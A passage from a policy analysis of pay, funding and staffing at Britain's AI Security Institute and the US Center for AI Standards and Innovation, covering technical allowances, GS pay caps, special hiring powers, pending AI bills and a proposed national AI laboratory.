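Besides pay, AISI offers work that is hard to find elsewhere. Staff can test models before companies release them, publish research and advise ministers, without having to develop a commercial product. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the US to get access to Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after the company announced the model.

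That part of the offer depends on other people's decisions. AISI has no regulatory power, so companies could restrict its access, and a future government could give it less interesting work. A researcher who had taken a large pay cut for the mission would then have good reason to leave, as many of the US Digital Service's original staff did in 2025.

### Colleagues without the allowance

AISI had about 200 staff in June 2026, more than 100 of them technical, according to *Director AISI*, its advertisement for a new director. A month earlier, the New York Times had put the total at roughly 100, probably because it counted only the technical staff. Nearly half of AISI's employees therefore work in policy, operations and other jobs that generally don't come with the technical allowance.

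The job of pay lead, who is responsible for improving specialists' pay, was advertised at £44,620 with no allowance. That is almost exactly 5 percent more than the base salary for a Level 4 technical job, so the two jobs may be in the same civil service grade, with the technical advertisement still using an older pay scale. A technical employee at Level 4 earns £85,000 to £95,000, about twice as much as the pay lead, because they also receive an allowance about as large as the pay lead's salary.

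Nobody appears to have surveyed AISI's staff about this. The program manager job advertised in 2026 comes with an allowance of at least £42,505. Judging by the California study, which compared people in similar jobs, the colleagues most likely to resent that allowance are those who manage projects or analyze policy.

The allowance can also raise technical staff's pay above the director's. AISI advertised the director's job at £100,000 to £162,500, so a director starting at the minimum would have a lower salary than a new Level 5 employee on £105,000. The director's whole £100,000 counts toward the pension, so including employer contributions, the director would receive £128,970 a year and the Level 5 employee £121,167. A researcher at the £145,000 ceiling would still receive far more than the director, at £164,923.

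AISI asked candidates for director to agree to stay for at least three years but said this would not be part of their contract, so a director could still leave for a better offer. Unlike reenlistment bonuses in the US Army, the salary doesn't depend on completing the period.

### Money and status under three prime ministers

AISI has survived a change of ruling party and a change of prime minister, and each government has given it money or a larger role.

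| Date | Prime minister | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Rishi Sunak, Conservative | The government launches the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a taskforce |
| February 2025 | Keir Starmer, Labour | The government renames it the AI Security Institute |
| June 2025 | Keir Starmer, Labour | The Spending Review provides £240 million |
| July 2026 | Andy Burnham, Labour | The government abolishes DSIT and moves AISI to the Cabinet Office |
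| October 2026 | Andy Burnham, Labour | The Treasury announces another £120 million |

The £240 million was part of DSIT's budget to carry out the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The later sum appears in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), which doesn't break it down into salaries, computing and outside research. Before that increase, The New York Times put the government's total backing for AISI at £360 million and noted that its US counterpart would receive about $10 million in 2026.

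The allowance takes up a small part of this money. If 100 technical staff receive an average of £60,000 each, it costs £6 million a year. The Spending Review set most day-to-day budgets for three years. Spread evenly over that period, £240 million would be £80 million a year, and the allowance would use about 7.5 percent of it. Raising every allowance by half would cost another £3 million a year.

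On the same figures, if half of the technical staff would not work at AISI without the allowance, the allowance costs £120,000 a year for each extra specialist. That is much less than many of the US schemes cost for each extra person kept, because the people AISI pays have far better-paid alternatives. The true share of staff who would not work there without the allowance is unknown, and it would be lower than half if many would have come for the mission alone.

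AISI therefore seems to have enough money to raise salaries, and the more likely obstacle is getting permission to do so. It has also awarded more than £27 million to over 60 outside research teams through its Alignment Project, enough to pay for the allowances for more than four years. These grants are a useful way to get work from experts who won't join the civil service, but they don't give ministers in-house experts who can interpret a test result the same day.

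The move to the Cabinet Office may affect that permission. AISI was a directorate of DSIT, so the prime minister could transfer it when he broke up the department. The government's *Machinery of Government changes* fact sheet lists AISI as moving together with AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector, but doesn't mention pay. The Cabinet Office issues pay guidance for the whole civil service, and now has to defend one of the largest exceptions to ordinary pay in its own department.

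In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member, warned that any such reorganization takes 12 months, the equivalent of three generations of frontier models. He asked for reassurance that AISI could keep its momentum, as Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans* reports. The minister, Ruth Anderson, replied by pointing to the new AI minister, who attends cabinet. The Institute for Government, a research organization, criticized the decision to abolish DSIT, noting that such changes create uncertainty for civil servants and can cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

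Uncertainty is a particular problem for an employer whose staff can easily find better-paid work. Departments set their own base salaries, so it is also unclear whether the transfer will move researchers to the Cabinet Office's pay scale and whether their allowance will shrink if their new base salary is higher. At the end of November, AISI's website still described it as part of DSIT.

### More work after the November letter

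AISI's directors wrote to Prime Minister Andy Burnham on November 29 about the growing risks from AI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). Burnham read two passages from the letter to a committee of senior MPs the next day, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). The directors warned in one passage that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and in the other that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's capacity to control it. Neither passage mentions staffing. Burnham called AISI "a global asset" and credited Sunak with establishing it.

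The letter still affects staff because the government responded by giving AISI more to do. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting. It will also offer its expertise to other countries and evaluate models for companies that want independent checks.

Burnham also suggested that independent experts could work inside AI companies to check how they manage risks. If AISI supplied those experts, they would work alongside people who might earn ten times as much, and the companies would have many chances to hire them. US bank regulators, which also compete for staff with the companies they inspect, pay everyone on a higher scale. AISI has an allowance and an unchanged ceiling. If it filled the post, it also has one person in charge of finding something better.

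### How the European AI Office pays

The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, does not appear to have an allowance like AISI's. It has recruited technology specialists as contract agents on the European Union's common pay scale. The highest group of contract agents starts at roughly €4,000 a month, and their contracts can last up to six years. The Office filled the senior post of lead scientific adviser separately, offering more than €13,000 a month.

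Its salaries are worth more than they appear because staff pay EU tax instead of national income tax. Most people who move from another country also get an expatriation allowance of 16 percent. But that allowance depends on where employees come from, not on what private companies would pay them, so an AI specialist gets the same percentage as a translator.

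## Pay at the US center for testing AI models

AISI's US counterpart is a center in the Commerce Department that tests advanced AI models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026. CAISI is part of NIST and pays its staff on NIST's pay bands, with no equivalent of AISI's technical allowance. NIST can also pay 15 experts much more under a separate power, which expires in August 2027.

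### Pay bands, fixed terms and guest researchers

In December 2025 CAISI advertised for an AI research scientist at a salary of $120,579 to $195,200, according to NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*. The minimum was the salary of a GS-13 at step 1 in Washington that year, and the maximum was the cap on GS salaries.

The scientist could work in Washington or San Francisco. The San Francisco office is close to many of the companies that CAISI works with and competes against for staff.

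CAISI's maximum salary is almost the same as AISI's, so it can't fully explain why AISI has grown so much larger. But American engineers can generally earn more elsewhere than British ones, and CAISI employs only US citizens, so it has a smaller pool of candidates.

Some of CAISI's other conditions probably put candidates off. A NIST vacancy notice for a cyber specialist offers an appointment that can be extended up to four years. The recruit may have to serve a trial year and would then lose the job unless officials certified in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Applicants must already hold a top-secret clearance with access to sensitive intelligence, so an engineer at an AI company who has never done classified work can't apply, whatever the salary.

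NIST issued the notice under direct-hire authority, citing a severe shortage of candidates. CAISI needs exceptional people, not just qualified ones, so it could face the same difficulty with that authority as GSA's Technology Transformation Services.

CAISI also works with people it doesn't employ. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* mentions guest researchers and collaborations with nonprofits, and one CAISI team takes part in a research fellowship program run by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. Guest researchers are normally still paid by a university or another employer, so the GS cap doesn't limit what they earn. But they may leave just as they become useful, and CAISI has to check whether their employers have an interest in the results.

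### NIST's power to pay 15 experts more

In August 2022 Congress let the secretary of commerce appoint up to 15 "critical technical experts" at NIST, regardless of the usual laws on hiring, job classification and pay. Their salaries can reach the vice president's official salary, which is about $292,300 in 2026, or $95,100 above the GS cap. Under U.S. Code's *Hiring critical technical experts* (2024), the power expires on August 9, 2027, five years after it became law.

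The freedom to choose whom it hires may help CAISI as much as the extra pay, as it probably did at DARPA. With it, CAISI could compare candidates carefully and pick the best one without a formal competition.

NIST does not appear to have published how many of the 15 posts it has filled, or whether any are at CAISI. The limit applies to all of NIST, so CAISI has to compete with other NIST research programs for posts. The law sets no fixed term for the experts and has no rule for what happens to their salaries after the power expires. When a similar power lapsed at the IRS, experts could at least finish their terms.

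The Energy Department has a broader but less generous version. The U.S. Code's *Special hiring authority for scientific, engineering, and project management personnel* lets it hire up to 60 scientists, engineers and other professionals at salaries up to level II of the Executive Schedule. That limit is $228,000 in 2026. If both agencies filled every post at the maximum, Energy would pay a total of about $1.8 million a year above the GS cap, and NIST about $1.4 million. Energy's version would cover four times as many people for slightly more money, but it would be less help in recruiting those who command the highest salaries.

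### Money and staff numbers

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Congress appropriated $10 million. The other $5 million comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies and lent CAISI $10 million, spread over two years. A loan is a poor way to pay permanent staff because the salaries continue after the money runs out. If CAISI had to repay the whole loan, that would use up a year's appropriation.

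Transformer puts AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's, while the Associated Press, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), puts it at about eight times. The estimates are consistent if the Associated Press left out the loan, and both imply that AISI has $80 million to $90 million a year.

CAISI doesn't appear to publish a headcount, but Transformer reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff as CAISI. That would mean CAISI has fewer than about 67 people if the comparison covers all of AISI's roughly 200 employees, or fewer than about 34 if it covers only the 100 or so technical staff.

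A budget of this size leaves little room for raises. Suppose CAISI has 50 employees with an average salary of $160,000, and benefits add 30 percent. Its staff would cost $10.4 million a year, more than the whole appropriation, before CAISI paid for any computing.

### Changes of leadership in 2026

CAISI had two directors between April and July 2026 and has had only an acting one since then.

| 2026 | What happened | Reported reason |
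|---|---|---|
| April | The White House removes the new director, Collin Burns, after four days | Partly hostility toward Anthropic, where he had worked |
| June | The administration stops CAISI from publishing its assessments of models | n/a |
| July | The next director, Chris Fall, resigns after three months | An official describes the appointment as temporary from the start |
| September | None of CAISI's six teams is hiring | n/a |
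| October | The administration plans to move three senior officials to the White House | Poor coordination with the Commerce Department |

*Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head when Fall resigned, and that Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks. They had not done so by early November.

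The plan to move officials became public in October. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported that the three would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the secretary of commerce had invited both men to help run CAISI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. It is unclear whether any of them have formally changed jobs.

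Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress CAISI's findings to please technology companies. Others think the change could give CAISI more influence and perhaps more money, ABC News reports. According to Transformer, CAISI played only a small part earlier in the year when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, although the center appears to have tested one of them shortly beforehand.

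### How much higher pay could have prevented

Burns had already accepted the salary when the White House removed him, so higher pay would not have kept him in the job. There is no sign that Fall left over pay either, and the three officials who may move to the White House would still work for the government.

Higher pay could have affected whether other staff left. The Associated Press reports that CAISI has lost people but doesn't say how many or why. Some may have left for AI companies that offered several times their salary, and others because their work had become less rewarding or they did not know who would be in charge.

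CAISI has attracted very good people on ordinary pay. According to Transformer, many people consider its technical staff among the best in Washington. They included Paul Christiano, who had led alignment research (work on making models do what people intend) at OpenAI. He and others presumably joined for the work, since they could earn far more elsewhere.

The administration has since made that work less attractive. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* points out that many leading industry researchers have sought university jobs, despite much lower salaries, because they want more freedom in their research. CAISI could offer some of that freedom until June 2026, when it had to stop publishing its assessments. A researcher who cares about publishing might not consider $95,100 a year enough.

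Burns's removal may also have made recruiting harder. Suppose a researcher would have to give up $900,000 a year at an AI company to join CAISI. If the White House could dismiss her within a week because of where she used to work, a salary of $292,300 instead of $197,200 is unlikely to change her decision.

CAISI's hiring pause also limits what higher salaries could do, because until it starts recruiting again, they could only help it keep the staff it has. NIST's *Careers at CAISI*, updated on September 30, 2026, lists all six teams as not hiring. NIST doesn't explain the pause, but the cause could be a lack of money, the vacant director's post or a wider restriction on hiring.

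### Pay clauses in the AI bills

Congress has not yet written CAISI into law, but the AI Security and Innovation Act would do so, as part of NIST. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), the version the committee considered in June, would let CAISI hire 15 critical technical experts. The provision closely follows NIST's existing hiring power, including the cap on pay at the vice president's salary, but reserves the posts for CAISI. The bill doesn't repeal the existing power, so NIST could in principle have 30 such experts until August 2027.

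The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts), would go further by letting CAISI pay technical experts more than the GS allows. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* doesn't give a maximum salary or a number of posts. The draft would also let the Labor Department hire 20 AI experts at GS-15 pay, which would speed up hiring but not raise salaries above the normal scale.

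| Hiring power | Number of experts | Maximum salary at 2026 rates | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, existing | 15 | $292,300 | August 9, 2027 |
| Energy Department, existing | 60 | $228,000 | n/a |
| CAISI, under the AI Security and Innovation Act | 15 | $292,300 | Five years after the bill becomes law |
| CAISI, under the Great American AI Act draft | n/a | Above the GS scale | n/a |
| Labor Department, under the same draft | 20 | $197,200 | n/a |

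The AI Security and Innovation Act authorizes $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032. Some members wanted more, but a House rule barred them from exceeding a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, Transformer reports. CAISI already has $15 million this year, including the loan, so the increase would be $5 million. Appropriators could keep providing only $10 million.

Under the bill, CAISI's legal basis and its hiring power would expire on the same day. If Congress passed it before the current session ends in January 2027, both would expire in January 2032, about nine months before the last year of authorized funding ends. The Commerce Department could keep CAISI open without a law, as it does now, but it might have no authority to continue paying the experts' salaries.

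The bill would not have protected Burns, because it lets the Commerce Department appoint the director but provides no fixed term or protection against removal. It also allows, but does not require, CAISI to publish its assessments. Two other provisions might do more to make the job attractive. The White House would have to include the director in interagency discussions of AI policy, and CAISI would have to report to Congress each year on its staffing gaps and how to fill them.

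The Great American AI Act draft would authorize $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029. It would also let CAISI charge fees to large AI developers and to the private auditors it would license to inspect those developers. As the SEC's experience shows, the value of the fees would depend on whether CAISI could spend them without waiting for an appropriation.

The draft could also make it harder to use outside help. Before a contractor, consultant or fellow did AI work for any agency, both that person and the head of the agency would have to certify that the work included no tasks reserved for government employees. Under this rule, a guest researcher could run a test but could not make an official decision based on the result. If department heads were slow to sign, CAISI would lose the speed that makes guest researchers useful.

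None of these proposals is law. House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the full House by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte and Trahan never introduced the Great American AI Act as a whole. In July they introduced its rules for advanced models as the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*).

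By early December, Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act and there were two rival proposals, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but it is unclear whether any would let the regulator pay more than the GS.

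If Congress doesn't pass the bills by early January, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The next Congress will have about seven months to renew NIST's existing power before it expires.

### What 15 experts would cost

Paying 15 experts the maximum salary would cost about $4.4 million a year, or $5.7 million if benefits add 30 percent. The table compares these costs with CAISI's current budget and the two amounts that Congress might authorize. The last column counts only the part of each salary above the GS cap, which is the extra cost if CAISI would otherwise fill the same posts at $197,200.

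| Yearly budget | Salaries of 15 experts | Salaries and benefits | Salary above the GS cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million, the 2026 appropriation | 44% | 57% | 14% |
| $15 million, including the loan | 29% | 38% | 10% |
| $20 million, AI Security and Innovation Act | 22% | 28% | 7% |
| $100 million, Great American AI Act draft | 4% | 6% | 1% |

With $20 million, CAISI could pay the 15 experts, employ 45 other people at the average cost assumed earlier, and have about $4.9 million left. A good part of that would go to computing, which the Federation of American Scientists estimates costs millions of dollars a year for serious work on evaluating models. With $10 million, CAISI could afford the experts only if it employed far fewer other people.

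The $1.4 million above the cap would also pay the salaries of seven more people at $197,200. CAISI would have to decide whether 15 better-paid experts could do more than 22 people at the normal maximum. For routine testing, 22 people might well do more. But if only a few people in the country know how to test for a particular danger, hiring seven others won't replace them.

If the higher salaries kept four people a year who would otherwise have left, the cost would be about $357,000 per person. That is close to the figures for the SEC in 2000 and for Veterans Affairs. None of these figures includes the value of better recruits.

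The extra pay would narrow the gap with AI companies without closing it. According to the Federation of American Scientists, new PhDs often receive twice the federal cap in total pay, and senior researchers five times the cap or more. At the 2026 cap, those multiples come to about $394,000 and $986,000. The higher limit would raise the most CAISI could offer from 50 to 74 percent of a new PhD's private pay, but only from 20 to 30 percent of a senior researcher's. Matching private pay for 15 senior researchers would cost CAISI $14.8 million a year, almost three-quarters of a $20 million budget.

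### What 15 experts could cover

Each AI model needs several kinds of tests, and CAISI has separate teams for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, the security of AI agents, and general abilities. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of the workload, even though only about five develop the most advanced US models and 15 experts would allow three for each.

Suppose each of the five companies releases four major models a year, and testing each model takes three weeks of work by one expert from each of those four fields. Testing would then need 240 weeks of expert time a year. Fifteen experts who each work 44 weeks a year provide 660 weeks, so this testing would use a little over a third of their time. They could spend the rest studying Chinese models, designing new tests and briefing other agencies.

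But if each company released eight models a year and each test took six weeks, the tests would take 960 weeks of work, far more than 15 experts could do. Even with the lighter workload, CAISI would have only three or four experts in each field. A fourth release in the same month might have to wait, and if one of three cyber experts left, CAISI would lose a third of its senior capacity in that field.

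Pay at CAISI matters more if Congress makes testing compulsory. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that required testing will work only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. It also suggests that, with so few companies to test, government testing could be set up faster than a new industry of private assessors and be more independent.

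Private auditors could also make it harder for CAISI to keep its staff. The draft Great American AI Act would have CAISI license these auditors and require large AI companies to hire them. The auditors would need people who know how to test advanced models, and CAISI's staff would be obvious candidates. The auditors could pay more than the GS cap because their clients would be among the world's richest companies.

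### Fairness and ties to industry

The experts DARPA hired under the special power worked within a much larger agency than CAISI, where 15 experts could be a quarter of the staff, or close to half if it has only about 34 people. The power would then work more like a second salary scale than a rare exception. The engineer who ranked sixteenth might do similar work on the same small team for $95,100 less, and would have good reason to feel badly treated.

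The experts could also earn about $39,000 more than the official salary of the secretary who appoints them. That could easily become embarrassing if a newspaper reported it, although the same is already possible at DARPA and the SEC.

CAISI could reduce resentment by publishing how it chooses experts and by letting other technical staff compete for the posts. It could also pay the experts different amounts. If it paid 15 people $240,000 each, the cost above the cap would fall from about $1.4 million to $642,000, and it could still offer higher pay to one or two exceptional candidates.

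Conflicts of interest are harder to avoid because the best candidates often come from the companies whose models CAISI tests. Some own shares in those companies and, like Tech Force fellows, might have to stay out of work that affects the companies. If three of the 15 experts had to stay out of testing for each of five companies, 12 would be available for each company's tests. But if eight came from the same company and had to stay out, only seven could test its models. CAISI therefore has a reason to recruit from several companies and from universities, and to require people to sell their shares.

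The Federation of American Scientists describes a proposal for a NIST foundation, a nonprofit that would raise private donations and run fellowships. This would help CAISI get around its small budget and the pay cap. But if an AI company were a major donor, it could be paying the people who judge its products. Compulsory fees are safer in this respect because a company can't threaten to withdraw them after a bad result.

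OpenAI has also urged policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press. A company may sincerely want a capable government tester, and it may also prefer voluntary tests to stricter rules. CAISI cannot require companies to give it access to their models, so it depends on their goodwill no matter how it pays its staff.

### A laboratory outside the civil service

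The Federation of American Scientists proposes that the Commerce Department set up a national AI laboratory as a federally funded research and development center. Such a center is a private organization that does research for a government agency under a long-term contract. One example is NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which the California Institute of Technology runs. Staff at these centers are not civil servants, so the GS pay cap and federal hiring rules don't apply to them.

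The laboratory could recruit people who would never join the civil service, and let them do basic research and publish it. The White House would find it harder to reorganize, because officials could not simply transfer its researchers to another office and its operator would normally choose the director. But the Commerce Department would still control the contract. It could cut the laboratory's funding and might try to restrict what the laboratory published.

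A small version of the new laboratory would have dozens of researchers and support staff and cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year, several times CAISI's appropriation. For a larger version, the Federation of American Scientists points to the Software Engineering Institute, which does research for the Defense Department with about 700 staff and a budget of about $130 million. That comes to about $186,000 per employee for everything, including computers and offices, so freedom from the pay cap evidently doesn't guarantee that such a center can afford to pay like an AI company. Paying 40 researchers twice the GS cap would cost the new laboratory $15.8 million a year in salaries alone.

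Other government laboratories of this kind have had problems that higher pay would not solve. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges complaints that the Energy Department managed its laboratories too closely, that agencies renewed contracts without properly considering alternatives, and that some centers drifted from their original missions.

The laboratory could also weaken CAISI by drawing away its staff. If it paid twice as much for similar research, many of CAISI's best people would have reason to move there. The government would keep their skills, but the Commerce Department would still need its own experts to set the laboratory's work, judge the results and advise officials. The Federation of American Scientists wants CAISI to oversee the laboratory and exchange staff with it, which would probably work only if CAISI could also raise its pay.

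A new laboratory would also take time to set up. For the Commerce Department's existing cybersecurity center, about 17 months passed between the first public notice, in April 2013, and the award of the contract. On the same schedule, a notice in January 2027 would lead to a contract in June 2028, ten months after NIST's power to hire 15 experts expires.
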